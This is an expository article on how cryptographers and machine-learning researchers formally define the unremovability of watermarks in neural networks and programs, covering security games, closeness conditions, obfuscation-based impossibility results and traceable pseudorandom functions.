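# Formal definitions of unremovability for model watermarks

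## What a model watermark is and how its security is defined

A model watermark is a hidden mark in a machine-learning model that lets the model's owner recognise a stolen or leaked copy. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers. This takes a great deal of data, computing time and expertise, but copying the finished weights takes little effort. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) considers the problem this creates for vendors. A customer who buys a network can pass it on or resell it, and the vendor needs some way to show where the copy came from.

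Such leaks do happen. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, note that Meta released its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, and that it appeared on BitTorrent within days. Mistral, another developer, traced a leak of one of its models to an employee of an early-access customer. To help a vendor identify which customer leaked the weights, Liu and colleagues give each licensee a differently marked copy. A yes-or-no mark is simpler, but still hard to define.

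Someone who steals a model's weights can change them at will, so a watermark that can be removed with little effort offers no protection. A watermark is unremovable if attackers of a stated kind almost never manage to remove it and still have a usable model. Most of a formal definition specifies which attackers are considered, how rarely they may succeed, and what counts as a usable model.

### Making, embedding and detecting a mark

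*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. The first generates a secret key, the second uses the key to produce a marked version of an original object, and the third, the detector, uses the key to label a suspect object "marked" or "not marked". Adi and colleagues use the same three parts but split the key into a secret marking key and a verification key that the owner can publish. The scheme for marking generated text in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) also has these three parts.

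Some watermark detectors read the model's weights. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of marking schemes for image classifiers, describes an early scheme of this kind by Uchida. The detector averages the filters (blocks of weights) in one layer, multiplies the result by a random matrix, and reads the sign of each resulting number as one bit of the message. The owner therefore needs access to the suspect model's weights. *EmbTracker* (2026) calls that assumption often unrealistic, since people mostly reach a model through an interface that shows only its answers. Liu and colleagues are less worried, because a court can order a defendant to disclose the weights.

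Other detectors need only the model's outputs on secret inputs. Adi and colleagues assigned a random label to each of 100 abstract images, called the trigger set, and trained a network on these along with its ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network without the mark gave the assigned label on 7% of the trigger images, and two marked networks gave it on all of them. All three networks had between 93.4% and 93.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, so a user would not notice a difference in accuracy.

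A detector can also read a mark from ordinary output, without the weights or special questions. *EditMark* (2025) calls this box-free watermarking. Christ and colleagues do it for language models by adding a small, secret random number to each bias in the last layer. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has one bias, so the marked model slightly favours some tokens and avoids others. Their detector adds up the secret numbers for the distinct tokens in a passage, and around 300 tokens can be enough. They also give a second detector for the same mark, which reads the biases directly. A theorem about one detector does not cover the other without a separate argument.

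Text watermarks are easy to confuse with model watermarks, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two. Many text watermarks are in the sampling code, the routine that picks the next token from the probabilities that the network computes. A model watermark has to be in the weights, because anyone who has the sampling code can rewrite it and, as Christ and colleagues point out, recover the unmarked model with no loss of quality.

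### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security by describing a game and bounding how often the attacker wins. The vocabulary here follows Shoup's tutorial on security proofs, *Sequences of Games* (2004). A game has two players, both procedures that may make random choices. The challenger is the honest player, which makes the keys and sets the task. The attacker (usually called the "adversary" in cryptography) may do anything within stated limits. A fixed rule, the winning condition, decides who wins. Because of the random choices, a given attacker wins with some probability. The game defines security as this probability being very close to a target for every efficient attacker, and the target is zero in a removal game.

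"Efficient" and "very close" are both defined in terms of the security parameter, an integer $\lambda$ that sets the size of the keys. An attacker is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in $\lambda$. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial in $\lambda$, it is smaller than one over that polynomial once $\lambda$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-\lambda}$ is negligible. It is smaller than $1/\lambda^{10}$ for every $\lambda \geq 59$, and it eventually stays below one over any other polynomial too. But $1/\lambda^{10}$ is not negligible, even though it is tiny for large $\lambda$. The two definitions fit together because an efficient attacker can repeat an attempt only polynomially many times, and a polynomial times a negligible quantity is still negligible.

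These are statements about large $\lambda$, and they may guarantee little at the sizes people use. For example, Christ and colleagues show that their text detector misses a marked passage with probability at most $\exp(-\varepsilon^4 T)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the added noise and $T$ is the number of distinct tokens. This bound is negligible in $T$, but at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it is too weak to be useful until $T$ reaches about 125, and the vast majority of responses in their experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

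### A removal game with four blanks

With this vocabulary one can write a general removal game:

1. The challenger generates a key $k$.
2. The challenger obtains an original model $M$ and embeds the mark, which produces the marked copy $M_k$.
3. The attacker receives $M_k$, together with whatever else the definition grants, and hands in a stripped model $S$.
4. The attacker wins if the detector, run with $k$, outputs "not marked" on $S$, and if $S$ is close enough to a reference model $R$, in the sense that $L(R,S) \le \ell$.

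The scheme is unremovable if every attacker in the stated class wins with probability at most $p$.

This definition leaves four things to specify. The first is the closeness condition, which here is the limit $\ell$ but can also require identical answers on some set of inputs. The second is the quality loss $L$, together with the reference model $R$ against which it is measured. The third is the attacker's resources, meaning its time, data, queries, and knowledge of the original. The fourth is the allowed success probability $p$. Christ and colleagues, whose game this one follows, take $R$ to be the unmarked original, allow all efficient attackers, and require $p$ to be negligible. *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (Liu and Zhandry, 2024), which studies marks in cryptographic programs, emphasizes the closeness condition, stating that an important part of any definition is what it means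 for the attacker's program to have "the same functionality" as the original.

A simple example shows what goes wrong when part of a security definition is left unspecified. Suppose a network sorts animal photographs into ten equally common kinds and is right 93% of the time. Its owner picks 100 abstract pictures, assigns each a random label from the ten, and trains the network to output those labels. The detector outputs "marked" if a suspect network gives the assigned label for at least 90 of the 100 pictures.

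Without the closeness condition, the attacker can set every weight to zero. The network then gives every picture the same label. It matches about ten of the trigger labels, so the detector outputs "not marked" and the attacker wins with a model that is right one time in ten. Adi and colleagues mention this attack and list the useless model among the trivial cases that a definition must exclude.

A closeness condition can also be too strict. Suppose $S$ must give the same answer as the marked copy on every possible picture. The trigger pictures are among them, so $S$ reproduces the trigger labels and the detector outputs "marked". No attacker can win, however weak the mark, so a proof of unremovability under this condition is worthless. This holds for any detector that uses only the model's answers. If the detector reads weights, unremovability still has to be proved, because an attacker can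 reorder the neurons in a hidden layer without changing the function the network computes. Lukas and colleagues used this reordering to attack DeepSigns, a scheme that keeps its mark in the hidden layers.

The choice of quality loss also affects which networks count as good. Two networks that each classify 93% of photographs correctly can disagree on as many as 14%, if their mistakes fall on different photographs. They are equally good under a condition on accuracy, but a condition requiring 95% agreement with the marked copy might rule one of them out.

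If the detector output "marked" on everything, no attacker could win the same game and the scheme would be perfectly unremovable, but it would also flag every competitor's model as stolen. Lukas and colleagues make this point about yes-or-no marks, noting that robustness alone is trivial because the extraction algorithm could always return the same all-ones message. A scheme therefore also needs soundness. Christ and colleagues require that, for any fixed object, the detector output "marked" with only negligible probability over a freshly generated key. In the toy scheme, a network made without reference to the trigger labels matches each random label with probability one in ten, so the chance of 90 or more matches is below $10^{-77}$.

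Lukas and colleagues fold both demands into one game. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the stripped model or an unmarked model that has nothing to do with the marked one, and the attacker wins if the detector tells the two apart hardly better than chance. The always-yes detector is right exactly half the time, so it loses. Adi and colleagues have a related requirement, non-trivial ownership, in which a fraudster must produce a key before the challenger trains the model and wins if the key then "verifies" it. (A detector that always outputs "not marked" needs no extra rule. The attacker hands back the marked copy untouched and wins.)

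No sound scheme is unremovable against an attacker who can build an equally good model alone. With enough labelled photographs and computing time, the attacker can ignore the marked copy and train a new network that is about as accurate. The new network doesn't depend on the key, so a sound detector outputs "not marked" with near certainty. Stronger soundness makes this attack more likely to succeed. The definition of unremovability therefore has to limit the attacker's resources enough to rule it out.

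Adi and colleagues say that one can limit the attacker's running time, its access to true labels, or both. They limit running time, which suits the cryptographic tools in their proof. Lukas and colleagues give the attacker unlimited computing power but labels for at most a third of its data. Christ and colleagues limit what the attacker knows about the original model. Requiring only that the attacker be efficient is not enough, because training is itself a polynomial-time procedure. This is awkward for Adi and colleagues' own game, where the attacker may also look up true labels.

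*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer measure, with separate limits on the size of the circuit that the owner and the attacker may each use. In its game, the owner sends a classifier and some queries, and the other party returns answers. Uniqueness requires that some party within the owner's limit answer with low error, so that an honest firm that trained its own model can clear itself. Unremovability requires that every party within the attacker's limit answer with high error. If the attacker's limit were as large as the owner's, the honest firm would count as an attacker and the two conditions would contradict each other. The definition can therefore be met only when the attacker's limit is smaller than the circuit size needed for honest training.

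The remaining parameter, $p$, cannot be zero because an attacker might guess the key. If the toy owner had picked the trigger set from a public catalogue of 1,000 sets, an attacker could pick one at random, train the marked copy to give other labels on it, and win about once in a thousand tries. A guess at a random key of $\lambda$ bits is right with probability $2^{-\lambda}$, which is negligible but still positive. A constant $p$ such as 1% is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds, because among 100 thieves who work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

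### The order of the quantifiers

A removal game bounds the chance that an attacker finds a good unmarked model. A watermark can be "unremovable" even though such a model exists, as one does for every scheme in the toy setting, where the owner still has the unmarked original.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies the existence question separately. The question is whether, given a marked network, a region of ordinary inputs and a size limit, there is a network $N'$ within the limit that agrees with the marked one everywhere in the region and gets at least one trigger answer wrong. It has the form "there is a network $N'$ such that for all inputs $x$". Software that checks whether two networks are equivalent handles only the "for all inputs" part, for one candidate $N'$ at a time. As Wurm observes, showing that one candidate fails doesn't rule out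 that another attacker could succeed. A proof that no such $N'$ exists would be stronger than a win for the owner in the removal game, because it would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing time. A proof that one does exist would not settle whether anybody could find it.

The order also matters for the key and the original model. A removal game fixes the attacker and then draws the key at random. If the key came first, one could pick an attacker with the key written into its code. Similarly, nobody can prove unremovability for every original model $M$ and every attacker, because for each $M$ there is an attacker that ignores its input and outputs $M$. Christ and colleagues therefore draw the original model from a distribution that the attacker only partly knows. Soundness also depends on the order. As the toy detector shows, it is possible to guarantee that a random key almost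 never gives a false alarm on a model fixed in advance. This guarantee cannot extend to models chosen after the key is drawn, because anyone who knows the key can train a fresh network on the trigger set.

The difference between having an attack for each scheme and having one attack that works on all of them also matters in experiments. Lukas and colleagues found that each scheme they surveyed failed against at least one attack, but no single attack from the literature removed every mark. They then combined attacks into one that removed every mark in their sample.

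### Which model is the reference?

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on which model is used as the reference. Suppose the toy mark lowers accuracy from 93% to 91%, and an attacker removes it and ends up with a network $S$ that is right 90% of the time. The rule is that $S$ may be at most two points worse than the reference. The attack fails if the reference is the unmarked original, because $S$ is three points worse, but succeeds if the reference is the marked copy, because $S$ is only one point worse.

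Lukas and colleagues distinguish embedding loss, the drop in accuracy from the unmarked to the marked model, from stealing loss, the drop from the marked to the stripped model. If the original model is the reference, both losses count against the attacker. This favours the owner, and oddly, a mark that does more damage leaves the attacker less accuracy to lose. If the marked model is the reference, only stealing loss counts, so the test is whether the stripped model is about as good as the one the attacker stole.

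One can also measure error against the true labels instead of a reference model, as Głuch and colleagues do. A stripped model that is better than the original then counts as good, whereas a rule about agreement with the original could reject it for being different. This approach requires someone to know the true labels, which is reasonable for photographs of animals, but it is much less clear what the true answer would be for an essay.

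The choice between the original model and the marked copy hardly affects the results when the measure is accuracy and the watermark changes accuracy as little as Adi and colleagues' does. Their marked networks stayed within half a percentage point of the unmarked ones on both small image collections. The choice matters far more when the measure is agreement or distance between models, because the original and the marked copy can differ considerably on those measures even if they are equally accurate.

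### The usual wording in 2026

Papers that propose new schemes seldom include a security game. Liu and colleagues' threat model, from November 2026, is typical and more careful than many. The attacker has the marked weights and may change them in any way while trying to keep the model useful. It has "limited computational resources", so it cannot train an equivalent model from scratch or use large-scale distillation (training a new model on the old one's outputs). The owner keeps the original weights secret. Any successful removal must cause "a significant degradation in model performance".

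The threat model addresses all the right concerns. It does not count removing the watermark as a success if the model becomes useless, and it excludes attackers who can afford to train a model honestly, on the sensible economic grounds that they have no reason to steal one. But it does not quantify "significant" or "limited", so it is unclear whether an attacker who spends 5% of the training cost and loses two points of accuracy has broken the scheme. It also does not specify an allowed success probability. Liu and colleagues report strong results against the attacks they tried, but the threat model is too loose to support a theorem or a clean refutation.

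*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026), from the same month, does specify these quantities. Its detector compares the probability of a generated text under the marked model with its probability under the unmarked base model. The owner keeps both models. The detector outputs "marked" when the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second reaches a threshold $\tau$. The chance that it wrongly flags text from the base model is at most $e^{-\tau}$, or under 5 in 100,000 for $\tau = 10$. The attacker may choose its modification after trials on calibration text, but a stated budget limits how far the modification can shift the scores of candidate tokens relative to one another at each step. Under that budget, a theorem bounds the chance that the detector misses the watermark.

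The closeness condition here limits only the size of the change to the model, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds that limit while preserving the model's quality. Such an attacker seems realistic. In the paper's experiments, 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute, cut the detection rate to 28.8% on Llama-2-7B and 11.6% on Mistral-7B. The upper bounds for held-out text all stayed at 1.0, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

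## Watermarked programs: exact copies, near copies and useful copies

Cryptographers defined unremovability for ordinary programs before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Closeness is simple to define for programs because two programs either return the same output on a given input or they don't. A definition can require the thief's program to match the original on every input, on most inputs, or only to perform the task that made the original valuable. It must also specify how far the marked copy may differ from the original, and that limit determines whether watermarking is possible.

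### A definition that no scheme can meet

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) defines watermarking for Boolean circuits, which are programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed-length inputs and outputs. The algorithm Mark uses a key $K$ to put a message $m$ into a circuit $C$, and Extract uses the same key to read the message back. The marked circuit must compute exactly the same function as $C$ and be at most polynomially larger. Soundness has the same form as in Christ and colleagues' scheme, with a circuit fixed in advance and a random key.

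Their unremovability condition compares two players. The attacker $A$ receives the marked circuit. The simulator $S$ never sees any circuit, and can only choose inputs and learn what $C$ returns on them. For every efficient $A$ there must be an efficient $S$ such that, for every $C$ and $m$,

$$\Pr[A \text{ outputs an unmarked copy of } C] \;\le\; \Pr[S \text{ outputs a copy of } C] + \text{a negligible amount}.$$

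A "copy" here is a circuit that agrees with $C$ on every input, and it is "unmarked" if Extract does not return $m$.

The comparison with $S$ accounts for functions that are easy to learn. Suppose $C(x) = x \oplus s$, where $s$ is a secret string and $\oplus$ is exclusive or. A single query at $x = 0$ returns $s$, and anyone can then write a new program for the function from scratch, which no mark could survive. The definition doesn't count this as a failure of the scheme, because $S$ succeeds just as often as $A$.

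Barak and colleagues proved that learnable functions are not the only obstacle. Most of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If such functions exist, no scheme meets the definition. For schemes whose two algorithms run in polynomial time, the result needs no assumption.

The proof uses a specially built family of circuits. Anyone who holds a circuit that computes the same function as a circuit $C$ in the family, however it is written, can efficiently reconstruct $C$, but someone who can only query the function cannot. The attacker takes the marked circuit, reconstructs $C$ and outputs it. Since $C$ does not depend on the key, soundness implies that Extract almost certainly finds nothing in it. The simulator fails because if it could produce any copy, it could also reconstruct $C$.

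This theorem applies only to schemes meant to protect every circuit, and the counterexamples are, as Barak and colleagues admit, somewhat contrived. A scheme for one useful family of programs could still exist. However, the theorem holds even under a definition that strongly favors the owner. An attacker who erases the mark but changes the output on a single input fails, because the result does not count as a copy.

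### Obfuscation as a mark remover

The same paper contains an attack that works on every circuit, not just contrived ones. It uses an indistinguishability obfuscator, an algorithm $O$ that rewrites a circuit without changing its function and with at most a polynomial increase in size. The security requirement concerns pairs of circuits. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ have the same size and compute the same function, then for every efficient algorithm $A$,

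$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C_1)) = 1] - \Pr[A(O(C_2)) = 1]\bigr|$$

is negligible. In other words, no efficient algorithm can tell from the rewritten circuit which of the two it came from.

Barak and colleagues show that such an obfuscator exists if running time doesn't matter. Given a circuit, it searches through all circuits of that size in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the same function. Two circuits with the same size and function therefore become identical, even if one had a mark and the other didn't. The search takes exponential time, so an efficient attacker can't run it, and Barak and colleagues saw only very slight hope for an efficient version. But in 2021 Jain and colleagues constructed one from a combination of four assumptions about hard problems, according to the revised version of *Beyond Software Watermarking* (Goyal, Kim and colleagues, 2020).

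With an efficient obfuscator, removing a mark takes one step. The argument that it works is longer:

1. The owner draws a key $K$, marks $C$, and gives the attacker the marked circuit $M_K$. It computes the same function as $C$, because the definition requires that.
2. The attacker hands in $O(M_K)$. Obfuscation preserves the function, so this is a perfect copy and meets the closeness condition.
3. Now imagine a circuit $C'$, which is $C$ with useless gates added until it is as large as $M_K$. Nobody builds $C'$ during the game. It only appears in the proof. (The proof assumes that the size of a marked circuit depends on the size of the original and not on the key, so $C'$ doesn't depend on the key either.)
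4. Since $O(C')$ has nothing to do with $K$, soundness implies that Extract finds a mark in it with only negligible probability.
5. $C'$ and $M_K$ have the same size and function, so no efficient algorithm can distinguish $O(C')$ from $O(M_K)$. Extract with the key built in is an efficient algorithm. It therefore finds a mark in $O(M_K)$ at most negligibly more often than in $O(C')$.
6. So Extract almost never finds a mark in $O(M_K)$, and the attacker almost always wins.

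The attacker doesn't need to know anything about how the mark works. Barak and colleagues applied the argument to "occasional" watermarking, the weakest definition they could think of, which requires only that each attacker sometimes fail on at least one circuit and message. Even this is impossible if an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists.

The attack would still work under a weaker closeness condition on the attacker's program, because $O(M_K)$ agrees with the original on every input and so meets any such condition. However, step 5 requires the *marked* copy to compute exactly the same function as the original.

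### Letting the marked copy make mistakes

Barak and colleagues themselves noted that if the marked program need only approximate the original, the owner could change its output on one random input and then use an obfuscator to hide the change. In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (2016), Cohen, Holmgren, Nishimaki, Vaikuntanathan and Wichs proved that watermarking is possible when the marked program may differ from the original on a negligible share of inputs. Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis credit them with the first positive results for watermarking. These results cover certain families of pseudorandom functions and assume indistinguishability obfuscation, the same assumption that rules out watermarking when the marked program must match the original exactly.

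A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a function $F_k$ whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key $k$. Encryption schemes and login tokens use PRFs. A company might give each employee a program that computes $F_k$ and want to recognise the program if somebody leaks it.

The first example is a mark on a single input. The owner picks a random input $x^*$ and writes a program that returns a special value there and $F_k(x)$ everywhere else. An honest user will practically never come across $x^*$. Obfuscating this marked program no longer erases the mark. The padded original $C'$ and the marked program $M_K$ return different values at $x^*$, so they don't compute the same function, and the obfuscator's security property doesn't apply to them. Obfuscation also preserves the function a program computes, so the special value survives. The owner can detect the mark by running the suspect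 program on $x^*$.

One special input is too few, though, if the thief's program may make mistakes. A thief can make the program return nonsense on a random half of all inputs, which removes the mark half the time. A large hidden set of special inputs solves this problem. Suppose inputs have 300 bits and $2^{100}$ of them are special. These are only a $2^{-200}$ share of the total, so a randomly chosen input will almost never be special. Cohen and colleagues use ciphertexts of an encryption scheme as the special inputs. The marked program contains the decryption key, recognises a special input by decrypting it, and returns an output that carries the mark. Obfuscation hides the key from the thief.

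The detector generates many special inputs, which the thief can't distinguish from others, and runs the suspect program on them. If the stolen program agrees with the marked copy on 60% of all inputs, it must agree on roughly 60% of the special ones, since otherwise one could use the program to tell ciphertexts from random strings. Out of 1,000 special inputs, it should return the marked output on about 600, and the chance of fewer than 500 is at most about two in a billion. An unrelated program with long outputs would match on practically none, so the detector can set its threshold anywhere between almost zero and 500.

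In this scheme, as Quach and colleagues describe it, marking a program requires a secret key, but anyone can extract the mark. The scheme remains secure even if the attacker can ask for marked versions of other programs. Goyal and colleagues point out that when a detector only runs the suspect program, anyone who can detect the mark must be able to find inputs on which the marked and unmarked programs disagree. Because extraction is public, the thief can produce these inputs too, but can't write a program to recognise them when the detector uses them. Similarly, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but the ciphertext can look random even to other people who have that key.

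The possibility result initially depended on obfuscation, but in 2017 Kim and Wu gave a PRF watermarking scheme that assumes only the hardness of learning with errors, a standard problem about solving noisy linear equations.

### How much agreement must the thief keep?

Under Cohen and colleagues' closeness condition, the thief's program counts as a near copy if it agrees with the marked one on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, because even a badly damaged program must then carry the mark. Cohen and colleagues also prove lower bounds on $\varepsilon$, and a few simple attacks show why some bound is unavoidable.

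A thief can run the marked program on $q$ random inputs, store the results in a table, and hand in a program that returns the stored answer if there is one and zero otherwise. This program agrees with the marked copy on at least $q$ of the $2^n$ inputs of length $n$. It contains no trace of the mark, because random inputs are almost never special. So $\varepsilon$ has to be larger than $q/2^n$ for every polynomial $q$, which in effect means it can't be negligible. The lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is much higher when outputs are short. If the PRF returns a single bit, a program that always returns zero is right on about half of all inputs, so $\varepsilon$ must be above one half. With 128-bit outputs, a constant program is right on only about a $2^{-128}$ fraction of inputs, so this problem disappears.

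When the mark carries a message, such as a customer's name, $\varepsilon$ must be above one half even if the outputs are long. Suppose a thief receives a PRF program marked with the message "Alice" and gets the owner to mark a different PRF program with "Bob". The thief then combines them into one program that runs Alice's program on inputs that begin with 0 and Bob's on inputs that begin with 1. The result agrees with each marked program on half of all inputs. If $\varepsilon$ were one half, the result would count as a near copy of both programs, and the detector would have to return both "Alice" and "Bob", but it can return only one message. A threshold slightly above one half avoids this contradiction because, apart from chance matches, no program can agree with each of two unrelated PRFs on more than half of the inputs.

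This barrier comes partly from the winning condition. Liu and Zhandry count the attacker as successful only if the detector returns none of the messages in the attacker's marked copies. Under that rule, either name is an acceptable answer for the stitched program, so the contradiction goes away. This rule is more sensible for many purposes, since an owner who can identify one of two colluding customers has a case against that customer.

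No choice of $\varepsilon$ makes a watermark unremovable if the function is learnable from examples. The thief runs the marked program on random inputs, gives the results to a learning algorithm, and submits the program it produces. Special inputs make up a negligible share of the total, so with overwhelming probability none of them is among the examples. The examples are then the same as those the unmarked program would have given, so the learned program doesn't depend on the marking key, and a sound detector finds no mark in it. Allowing the marked copy to err defeats the obfuscation attack but not this one. The learning attack fails on PRFs because an algorithm that could predict their outputs from examples would break their security.

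### A stolen program that fails the test and still works

Agreement on whole outputs is easy to define but often the wrong measure. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, a thief keeps the marked program but has it return only the first quarter of each output.

Suppose $F_k$ outputs 128 bits. The thief's program runs the marked copy, keeps the first 32 bits and replaces the other 96 with zeros. It agrees with the marked copy only when those 96 bits are already zero, which happens on a fraction of about $2^{-96}$ of inputs. This isn't a near copy under any reasonable $\varepsilon$, so the definition allows the detector to fail on it and treats the thief as having destroyed the program.

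Suppose a stockbroker uses $F_k$ to encrypt orders of 16 characters, each 8 bits long. To send an order $m$, the broker's software picks a random $r$ and transmits $r$ together with $m \oplus F_k(r)$. The thief intercepts the message, computes the first 32 bits of $F_k(r)$, and recovers the first four characters. If the order was "SELL 500 SHARES.", the thief reads "SELL", which may be all the thief wanted to know. Cryptographers would call the encryption scheme completely broken, because the thief can tell an encrypted order to sell from an encrypted order to buy.

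According to Goyal and colleagues, none of the existing watermarks for PRFs remained secure against this attack. The designers had put the mark into the function's outputs and relied on the thief to preserve most outputs exactly. The scheme of Cohen and colleagues offers a little protection, since its detector can recover a quarter of the message's bits from a program that returns a quarter of the output bits. But a thief can evade this detector with a program that returns only the parity of the output, which is 0 if the output has an even number of ones and 1 if it has an odd number.

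A single parity bit is enough to break the PRF in the usual sense, which means telling its outputs from random strings. Given an input $x$ and a string $y$, the thief checks whether the parity of $y$ matches the parity of $F_k(x)$. The parities always match if $y$ is the true output, but only half the time if $y$ is random. A guess based on one pair is right 75% of the time, and with 20 pairs, all of them true or all random, the thief is wrong less than once in a million tries.

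### Closeness as winning a security game

Goyal and colleagues therefore replace the agreement test with this distinguishing task. They define a *traceable PRF*, in which each user's key carries that user's identity. The thief submits a program $D$ that only has to distinguish the PRF's outputs from random ones. To test it, the challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, it shows $D$ random inputs with the true outputs of the PRF, and on tails, random inputs with the outputs of a truly random function. $D$ guesses how the coin fell and counts as a good program if it is right with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ may be any non-negligible quantity.

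Whenever $D$ is good, the tracing algorithm must name at least one user whose key the thief had, except with negligible probability. It must almost never name anyone else. The guarantee now covers the quarter-output program, because comparing 32 bits turns it into a nearly perfect distinguisher. It also covers the parity program and a program with full outputs that is right on only 1% of inputs.

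The inputs in this game must be random. If $D$ could choose its own inputs, as in the standard definition of a PRF, the definition would be impossible to meet. The thief could store one random input $x$ and its output $y$ in $D$, which would then query the value at $x$, compare it with $y$, and guess correctly almost every time. Nobody could trace such a program, because the marked and unmarked keys almost certainly give the same output at $x$, so $y$ contains no information about whose key produced it. As Goyal and colleagues observe, the program is also useless to a thief, who needs the function on inputs that other people choose. With random inputs, the stored pair almost never comes up, so a good distinguisher has to contain information about the function on a noticeable share of its inputs.

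The tracing method uses hidden inputs. With four users, whose identities are 0 to 3, the owner can generate inputs with a hidden index from 0 to 4. On these inputs, each user's key gives the correct output only if the index is no larger than the user's identity. Inputs with an index look like random ones and are a negligible share of all inputs, so in ordinary use every key seems to work everywhere. If a distinguisher made from user 2's key is right 90% of the time, it keeps this rate on inputs with index 0, 1 and 2, but drops to 50% at index 3, where user 2's key no longer gives the true output. The tracer looks for the drop and names user 2. A thief without user 2's key couldn't cause a drop at that point, because only that key behaves differently on index 2 and index 3.

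The actual algorithm searches for the drop without trying every identity, and it runs the search twice because a distinguisher might detect that the inputs have changed and stop working. Goyal and colleagues build one version from standard lattice assumptions that is secure when the thief has one key. A second version, built from indistinguishability obfuscation and injective one-way functions, is secure against any number of colluding users. Both versions need about the same assumptions as earlier PRF watermarks, even though they meet a stronger definition. However, the definition requires the owner to create the tracing key together with the PRF key, whereas some earlier schemes use one tracing key for a whole family of functions.

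Liu and Zhandry extend the idea from PRFs to cryptographic keys in general. Each kind of key already comes with a security game, such as guessing which of two messages is inside a ciphertext. Let $\eta$ be the probability of winning that game trivially, which is $\tfrac12$ for a guess between two messages. The thief's program $C^*$ is good if

$$\Pr[C^* \text{ wins the security game}] \;\ge\; \eta + \gamma,$$

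and the scheme is unremovable for $\gamma$ if an efficient thief can produce a good program without a recoverable mark only with negligible probability. In the strongest version, this holds for every non-negligible $\gamma$. A program that guesses the message correctly 51% of the time would still have to carry the mark.

Some security games need changes before they can be used this way. A signature scheme is secure if nobody can forge a signature on a message that the owner never signed. But a thief with a marked signing key can sign a message in private, store the signature in the program, and have the program present it as a forgery. The challenger has no record of what the thief signed. To avoid this, Liu and Zhandry split each game into two stages. The thief uses the marked key freely in the first stage, then hands over a program that plays the second stage alone. Whether the program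 wins may depend only on what happens in the second stage. The usual forgery game doesn't fit this format. The game could instead ask for a signature on a random message chosen after the thief hands over the program. This would prevent the trick, because the thief can store signatures on only a tiny fraction of all messages.

The game-based definition also lets an owner combine watermarks. Suppose an encryption scheme uses two keys, one for a PRF that hides the message and one for an authentication code that detects tampering. The owner marks both keys, and a thief then produces a program that breaks the scheme. The scheme's ordinary security proof shows how to turn any such program into an attack on the PRF or on the authentication code. Liu and Zhandry's detector uses the proof to build both attacks, then runs the PRF's detector on one and the authentication code's detector on the other.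 At least one attack must work, so at least one detector must find a mark.

An agreement test wouldn't allow this, because a program that can tell apart the encryptions of two messages need not reproduce the PRF's outputs anywhere, so the PRF's detector might have nothing to test. Under the game-based definition, it is enough that the program wins the game. The theorem covers only security proofs that respect the two stages, but Liu and Zhandry show that many textbook constructions qualify.

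### From keys to trained models

The impossibility argument applies directly to neural networks, because a network with finite-precision weights is a program with fixed-length inputs and outputs that one can write as a circuit. If a mark leaves every output unchanged, an efficient obfuscator will remove it. An obfuscator that runs in polynomial time may still be too slow for a network with billions of weights, but some marks of this kind can be removed with much less computation. If an owner encodes a serial number in the order of the neurons in a hidden layer, a thief can erase it by sorting the neurons by the size of their first weight. The reordering doesn't change the network's function, as in the attack on DeepSigns. Sorting gives every version of the network the same standard form, which removes this one mark in the same way that the alphabetical search removes all marks that leave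 the outputs unchanged.

The argument assumes that the thief may submit any program. If the thief must submit a network of the original architecture, the obfuscated circuit does not qualify, but the sorted network does. The argument also does not apply to marks that change some outputs, such as the trigger labels of Adi and colleagues and the altered biases of Christ and colleagues. It therefore does not rule out the possibility, raised by Cohen and colleagues, that such marks could be unremovable.

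Their proof doesn't apply to ordinary trained networks, mainly because PRFs are designed to be unlearnable, whereas a trained network computes a function already learned from examples. A thief who can afford it can train a new network on the marked copy's answers, and if the special inputs are as rare as in the PRF schemes, the new network won't have the mark. An owner could try to make special inputs common enough for the mark to transfer, but the marked model would then make more errors in ordinary use.

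Hidden inputs are also harder to disguise in an image classifier than in a PRF. Every string of the right length is an ordinary input to a PRF, so a ciphertext that looks random does not stand out. Ordinary inputs to an image classifier are photographs, which don't look random. The abstract pictures that Adi and colleagues used as triggers look nothing like photographs, and a thief could add a filter that refuses to classify such pictures. For the PRF argument to apply to image classifiers, the owner would need trigger pictures that no efficient program can tell from real photographs, and a way to stop the thief from finding the special behaviour in the weights. In the PRF schemes, cryptographic assumptions guarantee both.

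Some cryptographic tools transfer to watermarks for generated content. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026), for instance, marks the output of image-generation models with a PRF and an error-correcting code whose codewords look random. But the secret key goes into the sampling procedure, not the weights, so this is not a model watermark.

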